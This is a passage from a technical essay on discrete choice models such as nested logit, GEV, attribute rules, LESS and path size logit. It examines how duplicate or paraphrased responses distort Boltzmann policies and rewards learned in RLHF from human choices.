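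Changing the shape of the noise while keeping it independent doesn't solve the problem with duplicates. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) considers a choice between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or between k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should be the same for every k. Yellott proves that, among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. Suppose instead that the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and that there are only two drinks, one with an appeal 1 higher than the other. The more appealing drink would be chosen 76 percent of the time with one cup of each, and roughly 91 percent of the time with 20 cups of each. The softmax rule therefore handles duplicates better than other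 models with independent noise when every option has the same number of them, but it has a problem when the numbers are unequal, such as 3 and 20.

Yellott also shows that choices between two options can't single out the Gumbel distribution, because other distributions predict the same results, but that adding choices among three options can. RLHF annotators mostly compare two responses, so even a perfect fit to their choices doesn't determine what they would choose from a longer list.

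The derivation still describes a chatbot's policy, even though a chatbot has no changing tastes. If we add independent Gumbel noise, scaled by β, to the reward of every possible response, with a separate draw for each wording of the same answer, and return the response with the highest total, we get exactly the Boltzmann probabilities.

### Can better menus save the rule?

A defender of Luce's rule can reply that Debreu defined the options badly. The listener was really choosing between two pieces of music and the commuter between two kinds of transport, and the rule gives sensible answers for those choices. Debreu anticipated this reply and asked how far one could redefine the options to fit the axiom before the axiom became a tautology.

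The reply works fairly well for a transport planner, who can list train, bus and car with little controversy. But Gul and colleagues warn that even there, what counts as a duplicate is rarely clear-cut and depends on the chooser. A commuter might care about a vehicle's color but not about whether it runs on rails. They therefore define duplicates by behavior. Two options are duplicates for a person if replacing one with the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else.

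Nobody supplies such a list for text. A language model assigns probabilities to token sequences, and someone has to decide which sequences count as distinct answers to "What should I cook tonight?" The policy's own behavior doesn't show which answers are distinct, because a Boltzmann policy without a base policy treats any two responses with the same reward as interchangeable. By Gul and colleagues' definition, "Make a risotto" would then be a duplicate of "Eat the leftovers" whenever the two had the same reward.

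Kovach and Tserenjigmid offer a way to find groups in choice data, but it runs into the same difficulty. They call two options similar if the odds between them are the same on every menu. A policy that satisfies IIA passes this test for every pair of responses, so the method would put them all in one group. The method could find real groups in people's choices, but it would need many choices from menus of three or more responses. It would also need a way to assign a group to a reworded answer that no annotator has seen.

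Sorting options into "same" and "different" also ignores degrees of similarity. "Fry the leftovers with an egg" adds something to "Eat the leftovers" but isn't an entirely new idea. Adding it changes nothing if it counts as the same option, and it gets a full share if it counts as a different one. With nested logit, someone still has to form the groups, but two options in a group can together count as more than one option and less than two.

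### Nested logit

According to Kovach and Tserenjigmid, nested logit is the most widely applied generalization of Luce's model. Economists have used it to study demand for cars, air travel and telephone service. It belongs to the generalized extreme value (GEV) family, in which the noise on different options may be correlated. Nested logit sorts the options into groups called nests, and for a chatbot each nest would be a meaning class.

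The model splits the noise into two parts. A wording y in class m has the utility

r(y) + η(m) + λ·ε(y),

where η(m) is common to the whole class and ε(y) is independent Gumbel noise for that wording alone. The nest parameter λ sets how much of the noise belongs to the wording. The distribution of η is such that η(m) + λ·ε(y) is again a standard Gumbel variable. At λ = 1 there is no common part, and the model is ordinary softmax. As λ approaches 0, all the noise becomes common. In between, the correlation between the noise on two wordings of the same class is 1 − λ², which is 0.75 at λ = 0.5.

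The choice probabilities follow in two steps. Within a class, η(m) is the same for every wording and can't affect which one wins. The wordings compete through noise of size λ, so the result is a softmax with temperature λ:

P(y | m) = exp(r(y)/λ) / Σ exp(r(y′)/λ), summed over the wordings y′ in m.

The utility of the winning wording, leaving out η(m), is Gumbel noise of size λ around the value

I(m) = λ · ln Σ exp(r(y)/λ), summed over the wordings y in m.

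Economists call I(m) the inclusive value of the class. Adding η(m) back turns the noise into a standard Gumbel variable, so the classes compete in an ordinary softmax with their inclusive values as rewards:

P(m) = exp(I(m)) / Σ exp(I(m′)), summed over all classes m′.

A response's probability is P(m)·P(y | m). These formulas assume β = 1. For other temperatures, βλ replaces λ in the first two, and I(m)/β replaces I(m) in the third.

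If all n wordings of a class have the same reward r, the inclusive value is r + λ·ln n, and the class's weight is n^λ·exp(r). The bonus for duplicates is λ times what it was. In the cooking example, risotto (A) has 3 wordings with a reward of 2, and leftovers (B) have 20 with a reward of 1:

| λ | Weight of A | Weight of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 54.4 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 51% |
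| 0.25 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 63% |
| Approaching 0 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 73% |

The two meanings are equally likely at λ = 1/ln(20/3), or about 0.53. An economist would estimate λ from people's choices, but someone designing a chatbot's target has to decide how much a paraphrase should count, because no observed choices determine this.

### Where independence survives

The odds between two wordings in the same nest are exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ) regardless of the other options, so IIA holds within a nest. For two options in different nests, the odds also depend on what else those nests contain. In the commuter's choice with λ = 0.5, where the buses share one nest and the train is in another, the odds of the train against the red bus start at 1 to 1. Adding a blue bus raises the weight of the bus nest from 1 to √2, which gives the train 41 percent and each bus 29 percent, and makes the odds 1.41 to 1. As λ approaches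 0, these odds approach the 2 to 1 that follows from Debreu's argument.

Adding a tram in a nest of its own would not change the odds between the train and either bus. To describe this pattern, Kovach and Tserenjigmid split IIA into two requirements that adding a third option, x, not change the odds between a and b. The first applies when x is similar to both or neither, and the second applies when x is similar to only one, as the blue bus is similar to the red bus but not to the train. They prove that keeping only the first requirement leads to a model with nests. Data could still contradict such a model, because it requires that among any three options, at least one pair keep its odds when the third is added. This follows because either two of the options share a nest or all three are in different nests.

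The resulting model is broader than nested logit. It requires a choice among nests followed by a choice within the nest, but a nest's weight can be any positive function of its contents. Nested logit also assumes that the weight comes from the inclusive value. A designer who dislikes that assumption can weight nests in some other way and still have IIA within each nest.

Debreu's objection can still apply between nests, because the nested logit model keeps the independence assumption there. If "make a risotto" and "make a pilaf" are in separate nests, adding pilaf takes probability from leftovers in the same proportion as from risotto, even though a person who wants pilaf would probably have settled for the other rice dish. The next section covers models with overlapping nests, which deal with cases like this.

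### Which values of λ make sense

Kovach and Tserenjigmid note that if λ is at most 1, the probabilities are consistent with random utility maximization for any rewards, but if λ is above 1, they may not be. People who maximize utility obey a rule called regularity, which says that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely, because they choose the new option only when they would otherwise have chosen an existing one.

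A large λ can break this rule. Suppose one wording for leftovers has a weight of 1 and risotto has a weight of 9, so leftovers get 10 percent of the probability. If λ = 2, adding a second wording with the same weight as the first raises the weight of leftovers to 2² = 4. Leftovers then get 31 percent, split evenly between the two wordings, so the original wording's share rises from 10 to 15 percent.

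Values of λ above 1 appear in applied work, for instance in a study of product bundles, where one item can make another more attractive. Experiments have also found people and animals violating regularity when similar options are added. So λ > 1 sometimes describes behavior correctly. But using it to correct for paraphrases in a policy without a base policy would favor meanings with many paraphrases even more, since n^λ then grows faster than n.

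### Nested logit as a training objective

A policy has no hidden tastes to divide into common and separate parts, but nested logit also solves an optimization problem, and that makes it usable as a target for training. Nested logit gives the entropy within classes a smaller weight than the entropy over classes, H(P). It maximizes

Σₘ P(m) · (average reward within m) + β · H(P) + βλ · Σₘ P(m) · H(π(· | m)).

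The problem can be solved from the inside out. Within a class, the policy trades reward against entropy at a temperature of βλ. The best it can do is a softmax at that temperature, and the reward plus weighted entropy it then achieves is βλ·ln Σ exp(r(y)/(βλ)), the inclusive value at temperature β. Substituting this for each class leaves

Σₘ P(m) · I(m) + β · H(P),

which is the familiar entropy-bonus problem with classes as options. Its solution gives each class a probability proportional to exp(I(m)/β).

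At λ = 1 the two entropy terms add up to the ordinary entropy bonus. At λ = 0 only the entropy over classes counts, and the objective has the same form as the one Baram and colleagues used to stop an agent from favoring duplicate actions. For values in between, each sampled response earns its reward plus

−β(1 − λ) · ln P(m) − βλ · ln π(y).

A language model can compute ln π(y) directly by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens. It can't compute ln P(m) this way, because P(m) is the total probability of every way of saying the same thing. The objective also falls outside a well-known family that Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki analyze, in which a chooser maximizes expected utility minus a sum of terms that each depend on one option's probability. The ordinary entropy bonus belongs to that family, with β·p·ln p as the term for each option. The class entropy doesn't, because the bonus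 for one wording depends on the probabilities of its paraphrases.

The version with a base policy replaces the entropies with KL divergences:

Σₘ P(m) · (average reward within m) − β · KL(P ‖ P₀) − βλ · Σₘ P(m) · KL(π(· | m) ‖ π₀(· | m)).

The same two steps give P(m) proportional to P₀(m)·exp(V(m)/β), where

V(m) = βλ · ln(average of exp(r(y)/(βλ)) over the base policy's wordings of m).

If all wordings of a meaning have the same reward, V(m) equals that reward for every λ. The KL penalty has already removed the direct effect of duplicates, so no correction is needed from the nest parameter. The parameter affects V(m) only when some wordings have higher rewards than others.

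### The best of many wordings

As λ approaches 0, the inclusive value of a class approaches the score of its best wording, because the largest term dominates the sum. If the scores are accurate, this is a sensible way to judge a meaning, because the user will see only one wording and the policy can choose the best one.

Reward models make errors, however, and the best-scoring wording is often one with a large positive error. Suppose every score is the true value plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The largest of n such errors grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n), though this formula overestimates it for small n. The average largest error, given earlier as 0.85σ for 3 wordings and 1.87σ for 20, rises to 3.2σ for 1,000. For the paragraph mentioned earlier, with 17 places where either of two synonyms fits, it would be about 4.5σ if the errors were all independent.

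In the cooking example with σ = 1, the best wording scores 2.85 on average for risotto and 2.87 for leftovers. With those scores, risotto's share at β = 1 and λ near 0 is just under 50 percent, not 73. Nested logit removes the direct bonus for having more wordings, but a response with more wordings still has more chances at a lucky score. Raising λ doesn't help, because it brings the direct bonus back.

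The second bonus is smaller than the first at high temperatures. For the 131,072 versions of that paragraph, ordinary softmax at β = 1 adds 11.8 points, and the best of as many errors with σ = 1 adds about 4.5. At β = 0.1 the order reverses, because the duplicate bonus falls to 1.2 and the largest error stays the same. In practice, near-identical wordings probably get similar errors, which would weaken the effect. (A later section describes other ways in which learned rewards go wrong.)

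Scoring a class by the average score of its wordings avoids the problem. The errors then tend to cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.58σ for the 3 wordings of risotto and 0.22σ for the 20 wordings of leftovers, and neither class has an advantage on average. Averaging does not remove an error that affects a whole class, such as a reward model's tendency to score leftovers too high.

The average has a different fault, in that it counts wordings the policy would never use. Suppose leftovers have 4 wordings with a reward of 1, and someone adds a rude one with a reward of −4. The average falls to 0, and at β = 1 risotto's share rises from 73 to 88 percent, although the 4 good wordings are still available. This violates regularity as well, since adding a wording for leftovers made risotto more likely. Under the best-wording rule, the rude wording would not have changed risotto's share.

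With a KL penalty, λ moves the policy between these two ways of scoring. V(m) approaches the score of the best wording as λ approaches 0, and the base policy's average score as λ grows without limit. The next table uses a case from the previous section. Risotto has a base share of 10 percent and a reward of 2. Leftovers have a base share of 90 percent, divided equally between wordings with a reward of 2 and wordings with a reward of 0. β is 0.5.

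| λ | Risotto's share | Share of leftovers answers that use the higher-scoring wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 10% | Approaching 100% |
| 0.5 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 (ordinary KL penalty) | 18% | 98% |
| 2 | 26% | 88% |
| Growing without limit | 45% | 50% |

If the differences in score are errors, 45 percent is the right share for risotto, and lowering λ below 1 moves the policy further from it. For Gaussian errors in a large class, variation in score adds σ²/(2βλ) to the class's effective reward, so halving λ doubles the bonus. Economists' usual range for λ therefore offers no remedy when there is a KL penalty. Values above 1 reduce the bonus, and they don't amplify the effect of the number of wordings, because V(m) contains an average where the inclusive value has a sum. But if the differences are real, a high λ makes the policy less responsive to them. In the bottom row, it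 uses the worse wordings for leftovers as often as the better ones.

A second reward model could reduce this conflict. One model would pick the best wording in each class and the other would score that wording, so each meaning would be judged by a sentence the user might see. If the two models' errors were independent, an error that helped a wording win would not carry over into its class's score. But two models trained on the same human comparisons would probably share many errors, so large classes would keep some advantage.

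## Responses that belong to several groups or are only similar

"Put leftovers in a risotto" answers the question about dinner by recommending both risotto and leftovers. Nested logit puts each response in exactly one nest, so a designer would have to put this one under risotto, under leftovers, or in its own nest. Economists and robotics researchers have developed choice rules that allow overlapping groups or degrees of similarity, but these rules give different probabilities. When risotto, leftovers and the combination are the only options and have equal rewards, the combination gets anything from none of the probability to all of it, depending on the rule.

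The examples in this section assume β = 1 and no base policy. With a KL penalty, three responses with equal rewards would keep the proportions they have under the base policy.

### The generalized extreme value family

*Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), by the economist Daniel McFadden, studies how people choose a home. A buyer may see two houses in the same town as almost the same option, and McFadden wanted a model that could estimate from data how similar they seem. He introduced the generalized extreme value (GEV) family of models, in which a single function G describes how the noise on different options is related.

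Write v(y) = exp(r(y)) for the value of response y. G takes the values of all the options on the menu and returns one number. It has to meet four conditions:

1. G is never negative.
2. Multiplying every value by the same positive number multiplies G by that number.
3. G grows without limit if any one value does.
4. Raising one value never lowers G, and raising a second value never increases the effect of raising the first. Higher mixed derivatives continue the pattern: with respect to an odd number of different values they are never negative, and with respect to an even number never positive.

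Any such function gives a choice rule,

P(y) = v(y) · G′(y) / G,

where G′(y) is the derivative of G with respect to v(y).

The formula describes people who pick the option with the highest reward plus noise, as in the derivation of softmax, except that the noise may be correlated across options. The probability that the noise on every option y stays below a threshold t(y) is exp(−G), with each value in G replaced by exp(−t(y)). Condition 4 keeps these probabilities from being negative. Condition 2 ensures that the highest total of reward plus noise has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by ln G. So ln G measures how good the whole set of options is, and an option's probability equals the rate at which ln G rises with that option's reward.

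The Boltzmann policy also has this last property. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that any policy that satisfies IIA and favors better options must be a Boltzmann policy, and that the property then means the menu's value must equal expected reward plus an entropy bonus. GEV models also have the property but don't have to satisfy IIA.

If G is simply the sum of the values, every derivative is 1 and the rule is ordinary logit. Nested logit comes from

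G = Σₘ ( Σ v(y)^(1/λ) )^λ,

where the inner sum runs over the responses y in class m.

### Membership in two nests

Commuters who drive to a station and continue by train have something in common with drivers and something with train passengers. Cross-nested logit handles such cases by letting an option belong to several nests. Wen and Koppelman (2000), in *The Generalized Nested Logit Model*, give each option a membership weight α(y, m) for every nest m. The weights of an option add up to 1, and

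G = Σₘ ( Σ (α(y, m) · v(y))^(1/λ) )^λ.

Suppose plain risotto belongs entirely to the risotto nest, plain leftovers entirely to the leftovers nest, and the mixture half to each. All three have a value of 1, and λ is 0.5. The nests are symmetric, so each has a probability of one half. Within a nest, the plain suggestion has a weight of 1² = 1 and the mixture has 0.5² = 0.25, so the mixture gets a fifth of the nest's probability. Across both nests, the mixture gets 20 percent and the plain suggestions get 40 percent each.

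The mixture would get 33 percent at λ = 1, as under ordinary logit. Its share falls to 6 percent at λ = 0.25 and to zero as λ approaches 0. The mixture acts like two copies, one in each nest, each with half its value. Halving a value has the same effect as lowering the reward by ln 2, or about 0.69, so each copy's reward is 0.69 below that of the plain suggestion in its nest. A copy is preferred only if the noise it doesn't share with the plain suggestion makes up the difference, and λ sets the size of that separate noise. As λ approaches 0, the separate noise disappears, so a diner in the mood for risotto always prefers the plain version.

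Some versions of the model behave differently. *A theoretical analysis of the cross-nested logit model* (Bierlaire, 2006) uses a formula that doesn't raise the weights to the power 1/λ, and half weights then give the mixture 33 percent for every λ. Under McFadden's original formula, which allowed nests to overlap but had no weights, a mixture that belongs fully to both nests would get 50 percent. Bierlaire proves that the weighted versions are equivalent once the weights are converted, so they differ only in what a weight of one half means.

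The mixture gets these larger shares because it has an advantage even over unrelated options. Suppose its only alternative is "Order a pizza," which has the same reward and a nest of its own. In Wen and Koppelman's version, each gets 50 percent. In Bierlaire's formula with λ = 0.5, the mixture gets 59 percent with half weights and 67 percent with full membership in both nests. Bierlaire also reports a way to normalize the weights that removes this advantage. In the example, it turns the half weights into quarter weights, which brings the mixture back to 20 percent when it competes with risotto and leftovers.

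Economists can estimate nests and weights from people's choices. Wen and Koppelman used data on 4,324 travelers who went between Toronto and Montreal by train, plane, bus or car. A nested logit model that grouped the car with the train fit about as well as one that grouped it with the plane, but the two gave different forecasts. A model in which the car shared one nest with the train and another with the plane fit better than either. Chatbot developers seldom have comparable data, and Pitis describes RLHF with nested or cross-nested preferences as an open research direction.

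### Choosing an attribute first

Gul and colleagues replace nests with attributes. In their attribute rule, a person first picks an attribute that at least one option has, with probability proportional to the attribute's value, and then picks an option with that attribute. If options either have an attribute or lack it, the rule is

P(y) = Σₐ (w(a)/W) · (1/N(a)),

summed over the attributes a of option y. Here w(a) is the attribute's value, W is the total value of all attributes on the menu, and N(a) is the number of options that have attribute a. The full rule also lets one option express an attribute more intensely than another.

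In their example, one airline flies to two destinations, and two smaller airlines each fly to a different one of them. A traveler who likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline picks the larger airline 75 percent of the time when the alternative is one of the smaller ones, and 50 percent of the time when all three are available. A Luce rule that matches the 75 percent would predict 60 percent when all three are available.

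The dinner suggestions have the same structure if "is a risotto" and "uses leftovers" are equally valuable attributes. The person picks each attribute half the time and then chooses between the two suggestions that have it. The mixture, which has both attributes, gets 25 percent of the probability through each, or 50 percent in total, and the plain suggestions get 25 percent each.

Paraphrases have the same attributes, so they split a fixed share of the probability. Adding the mixture of risotto and leftovers also does not reduce the probability of unrelated options. If risotto, leftovers and pizza each have a third of the probability, the mixture adds no new attribute, so pizza keeps its third.

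Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule is consistent with random utility maximization and that attribute rules can approximate any random utility model. According to *EBA Nested Logit Models*, GEV models can also approximate any such model. How much probability a mixture should get therefore depends on the attributes or nests someone puts into the model, not on the choice of family alone. Gul and colleagues see an advantage in their rule because an attribute has the same value on every menu and one can identify which attributes matter from sufficiently rich choice data. In cross-nested logit, by contrast, the modeler specifies the nests.

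Elimination by aspects, an older rule by the psychologist Amos Tversky, gives the mixture an even larger share. A person picks an attribute, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Someone who starts with "is a risotto" keeps the plain risotto and the mixture. Only "uses leftovers" can separate those two, so the person ends up with the mixture. Starting with "uses leftovers" also leads to the mixture, so its share is 100 percent.

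### Dividing by density

A robot that watches a person walk across a room has no obvious list of groups or attributes, because the possible paths blend into one another. Bobu and colleagues adapted the attribute rule to this setting. They describe each path by a few measured features, such as its length and its distance from obstacles, and treat paths with similar features as partly the same option. In their model, called LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), an option's probability is proportional to

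exp(r(y)) / D(y), where D(y) = Σ s(y, y′).

The density D(y) is the sum of the similarities s between y and every option on the menu, including y itself, which has similarity 1. For a continuum of paths, the sum becomes an integral.

If an option appears as n exact copies and nothing else resembles it, each copy has a density of n and a weight of exp(r)/n. Together the copies have a weight of exp(r), the same as a single copy would have alone.

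Some wordings are only similar, not exact duplicates. If n wordings have a similarity of s to each other and 0 to everything else, their combined weight is n/(1 + (n − 1)s) times that of one wording. This factor never exceeds 1/s, whereas the factor in nested logit, n^λ, has no upper limit. In the earlier example with 3 wordings for risotto and 20 for leftovers, LESS raises risotto's share from 29 percent to 68 percent if paraphrases have a similarity of 0.5, and to 73 percent if they count as exact duplicates.

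If the mixture has a similarity of 0.5 to each plain suggestion, and the plain suggestions have no similarity to each other, the mixture's density is 2 and theirs is 1.5. With equal rewards, the weights are 0.50 for the mixture and 0.67 for each plain suggestion, so the mixture gets 27 percent of the probability. Unlike the attribute rule, LESS doesn't raise the mixture's probability for having two attributes, and it lowers the mixture's weight because the mixture has two neighbors.

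Bobu and colleagues compute similarity with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between two options' features. The bandwidth σ sets how close two options must be to count as similar. If σ is tiny, only exact duplicates count, and an option without duplicates has a density of 1. If σ is huge, all options count as similar, so their densities are equal and cancel, which leaves the ordinary Boltzmann rule with its bias toward duplicates. To correct for paraphrases, σ must be large compared with the distances between responses with the same meaning and small compared with the distances between responses with different meanings.

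A Gaussian kernel can't reproduce the example exactly. If the mixture has a similarity of 0.5 to each plain suggestion, the two plain suggestions can be at most twice as far from each other as they are from the mixture, so their similarity is at least 0.06. A mixture halfway between them then gets 28 percent, and no bandwidth brings its share below that.

Bobu and colleagues choose σ by maximizing the likelihood of a sample of paths under the estimated density. Their formula includes each path's similarity to itself. If the kernel has its usual normalization, this term grows without limit as σ shrinks, so the formula as written has no best σ. The standard remedy is to leave each path out when estimating the density at its own location.

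LESS also violates regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely. If pizza has a third of the probability alongside risotto and leftovers, adding the mixture raises pizza's share to 35 percent, because the mixture lowers the weights of risotto and leftovers from 1 to 0.67 each but adds only 0.5 itself. The effect is stronger when the added option has a low reward. If pizza and "Eat the leftovers" are the only options and have the same reward, adding a rude wording for leftovers with a very low reward and a similarity of 0.9 to the polite one raises pizza's share from 50 to about 65 percent. This is a serious flaw for a chatbot, because every good answer has many bad near-copies.

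### Overlapping routes

Transport planners faced the problem of similar paths long before robotics researchers did, because two routes across a city often share roads. *A Microscopic Decision Model for Route Choice and Event-Driven Revisions* (2018) describes several of their solutions, including a cross-nested logit with one nest for every road link. Path size logit, a simpler solution, dates from 1999 and is still used, for example in *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026).

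Path size logit multiplies each route's weight by its path size. To compute a route's path size, planners divide the length of each stretch of road on the route by the number of routes that use it, add up the results, and divide the sum by the route's total length. A route with no overlap has a path size of 1. If n routes are identical, each has a path size of 1/n, so together they have the same total weight as one route.

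A route that follows one neighbor for half its length and another neighbor for the rest has a path size of 0.5. If the neighbors are equally long and don't overlap, each has a path size of 0.75. If these are the only three routes and their utilities are equal, the mixed route gets 25 percent of the probability. The three path sizes add up to 2, the same total the two neighbors had without the mixed route, so adding it doesn't change an unrelated route's share. LESS lacks this property because its density counts the full similarity between two options against both of them.

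A designer would have to decide what counts as a shared part of two answers, because text isn't already divided into units like stretches of road. Even for roads, *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) notes that such corrections depend heavily on which routes the modeler lists and how the modeler defines the correction. Nobody can list every text a chatbot might write, so any correction for text would have to work from a sample.

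### What counts as equally good

The rules disagree partly because they interpret equal rewards differently. This becomes visible when the mixture competes with plain risotto alone:

| Rule | Mixture's share against risotto and leftovers | Mixture's share against risotto alone |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 33% | 50% |
| Cross-nested logit, half membership, λ = 0.5 | 20% | 45% |
| The same, as λ approaches 0 | 0% | 33% |
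| Attribute rule, two equally valued attributes | 50% | 75% |
| Elimination by aspects, same attributes | 100% | 100% |
| LESS, similarity 0.5 to each neighbor | 27% | 50% |
| Path size logit, half overlap with each neighbor | 25% | 50% |

The attribute rule and elimination by aspects favor the mixture even in a direct comparison, because it has everything plain risotto has and also uses up the leftovers. Under these rules a second attribute adds value, so the three suggestions were not equally good to begin with.

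Giving each plain suggestion an attribute of its own can make the three suggestions equal in total value. Suppose plain risotto uses the fresh mushrooms, plain leftovers need no cooking, and all four attributes have the same value. Each suggestion then has two attributes. The mixture ties with plain risotto in a direct comparison, and among all three it gets 25 percent under both rules. This matches path size logit. For routes of equal length and utility, path size logit is an attribute rule that treats each stretch of road as an attribute and its length as the attribute's value.

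In cross-nested logit, the mixture is a compromise. When tastes within a nest are uniform, it is nobody's favorite, because people who want risotto prefer plain risotto and people who want leftovers prefer plain leftovers. If one of the plain suggestions is missing, the mixture is the best substitute for it, so it still gets 33 percent against risotto alone.

Real answers can be of either kind. A travel tip that recommends a museum and the café next door gives the user two useful suggestions, while a dish that is half risotto and half leftovers may disappoint people who wanted one or the other. But a good reward model would already score the travel tip higher for being more useful, so applying the attribute rule as well would reward the second suggestion twice.

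### Paths around an obstacle

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on people as well as in theory. They recruited 80 participants online and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and was told to choose a short path from start to goal that avoided the obstacle. In the control condition, one path passed the obstacle on the left, an equally long one passed it on the right, and a third went through it and served as the attention check. The experimental condition added two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand path. No participant saw both versions.

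In the control condition, 47.5 percent of participants went left. The Boltzmann model predicts that this share would fall to 23 percent with three paths on the right. LESS predicts no change if the three paths count as duplicates, as the researchers assumed. With three paths, 41 percent went left.

In a chi-square test, this result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (χ² = 6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (χ² = 0.72, p = 0.4). However, the experimental condition had only 37 participants, 15 of whom went left. With so few participants, the test could easily have missed a real departure from LESS.

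Bobu and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test, which finds how large a prediction error must be before the data can rule it out. That threshold was about 16 percentage points for LESS and about 28 points for the Boltzmann model. The gap between the models narrowed when they tested all four paths separately, because participants preferred one of the right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

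The chi-square tests also treat the control figure of 47.5 percent as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. A test that allows for chance in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the Boltzmann prediction, which is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The result suggests that people discount similar paths, but LESS is not the only model consistent with it. Nested logit with λ = 0.26 fits the 41 percent exactly, and even λ = 0.5, which predicts 34 percent, is well within the margin of error. The study appears to have no published replication.

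### What a robot learns from demonstrations

A model of human choice also affects what a robot infers from watching someone. If a demonstrated path has many similar alternatives, the Boltzmann model gives it a low probability under any reward that favors it, because the alternatives would score well too, so the robot learns little from it. From a path with few similar alternatives, the robot may draw too strong a conclusion. LESS evens out these differences.

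Bobu and colleagues simulated people who followed either the Boltzmann model or LESS and generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each. The robot identified the true reward better when it assumed the model that had produced the demonstrations, so LESS improves inference only to the extent that people behave as it describes. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that robots infer rewards very poorly when they assume Boltzmann choice and the person departs from it in some other way. Assuming the right type of departure often improved inference greatly, even when the robot assumed the wrong strength.

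In another simulation, the demonstrator judged similarity partly by features the robot couldn't observe. LESS still did better than the Boltzmann model, but Bobu and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in general. If the hidden features made every option look different to a demonstrator who followed LESS, that person would behave almost like a Boltzmann chooser.

They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The participants had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from their bodies. The arm could take too many paths to list, so the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of 10 to 1,000 paths. The researchers drew ten samples of each size and measured how much the robot's conclusions varied from one sample to the next.

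In the laptop task, conclusions based on LESS varied less with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but not significantly less with 300 or 1,000. LESS had a similar advantage in the table task. In the task about the person's body, the models differed significantly only at 1,000 paths.

When the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations together, the result reversed, and LESS was less stable than the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a dozen demonstrations usually include some from sparse regions, and that these demonstrations dominate the Boltzmann inference, so it reaches much the same conclusion with every sample. That conclusion could still be wrong. The experiment measured only stability, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so it can't show which model was more accurate for one demonstration or for twelve.

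### Later rivals

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) extends the Boltzmann model of people to a distribution over whole policies to capture systematic human mistakes, which are a different problem from duplicate responses. The paper notes that the original model is still widely used despite its shortcomings.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) directly tested how duplicates affect Jev, a commercial AI model that chooses from a menu of options. On a set of banking questions, adding a paraphrase of one option changed the model's top choice in 15 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 6 percent for other added options. On closely contested questions, the figures were 31 percent and 14 to 16 percent. When the paraphrase was last on the list, it mainly hurt the option it resembled, as the blue bus hurts the red bus. The effect persisted when neutral labels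 replaced the options' names and the wording moved into their descriptions.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning similarity from people's choices, so nobody has to define nests, attributes or a bandwidth. It uses a correlated probit model, in which the noise on all options follows a joint normal distribution and every pair can have its own correlation. The mixture gets 25 percent of the probability if all three responses have equal rewards and equal noise variance, the noise on the two plain suggestions is uncorrelated, and the mixture's noise has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise on each of them.

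Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices between two options, the usual format in RLHF, can't determine the correlations. When all options are equally good on average, annotators choose each option in a pair half the time, whatever the correlations are. If they compared only two dinner suggestions at a time, their answers would be the same whether the mixture's share among all three was 25 percent or 33 percent. Choices of the best of three options do determine the correlations.

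## How duplicates distort rewards learned from human choices

The calculations so far took the rewards as given. But developers estimate rewards from people's choices, and duplicates among the responses that annotators see can make those estimates wrong. A KL penalty stops extra wordings from adding weight of their own, but it doesn't correct these errors, so the policy still moves toward whichever meaning the reward model scores too high.

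### Lists of three

Xu and colleagues study populations like the dog lovers and cat lovers described earlier. Suppose 60 percent of people want risotto, 40 percent want leftovers, and nobody cares about the wording. Annotators pick the best of three responses, "Make a risotto," "Cook a risotto" and "Eat the leftovers." The people who want risotto split evenly between its two wordings, so the three responses get 30, 30 and 40 percent of the choices.

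A reward model that assumes softmax choice can match these shares only if it gives leftovers a reward ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher than each risotto wording. If the list had only one wording for risotto, the choices would split 60 to 40 in risotto's favor, and its reward would be ln(3/2), or 0.41, higher than that of leftovers. The extra wording reverses the ranking because softmax satisfies IIA, which these people's choices violate.

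The error grows as the temperature β falls. Suppose the base policy suggests risotto 80 percent of the time. With the reward learned from lists of three, KL-penalized training lowers that share to 75 percent at β = 1 and to 18 percent at β = 0.1. With the reward learned from pairs, it raises the share to 86 percent at β = 1 and to over 99 percent at β = 0.1.

### Longer lists

In practice a language model writes the lists, so their makeup varies. Let ζ be the probability that the base policy suggests risotto, and k the number of responses on each list. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the reward model ranks leftovers first if the share of people who prefer risotto is below

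F(ζ) = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ).

F is the average share of suggestions that are risotto on lists that contain both risotto and leftovers. If the two dishes had equal rewards, softmax would predict that people choose risotto from these lists a fraction F of the time. When they choose it less often, the fit gives risotto a lower reward than leftovers.

For ζ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 for pairs, 0.6 for lists of three and 0.66 for lists of four, so a dish that 60 percent of people prefer ties on lists of three and loses on lists of four. In this model, the threshold for pairs is 0.5 for any ζ, because a pair that contains both dishes always has one of each. On longer lists, the threshold rises with ζ, so the failure is more likely when the base policy already favors the popular dish.

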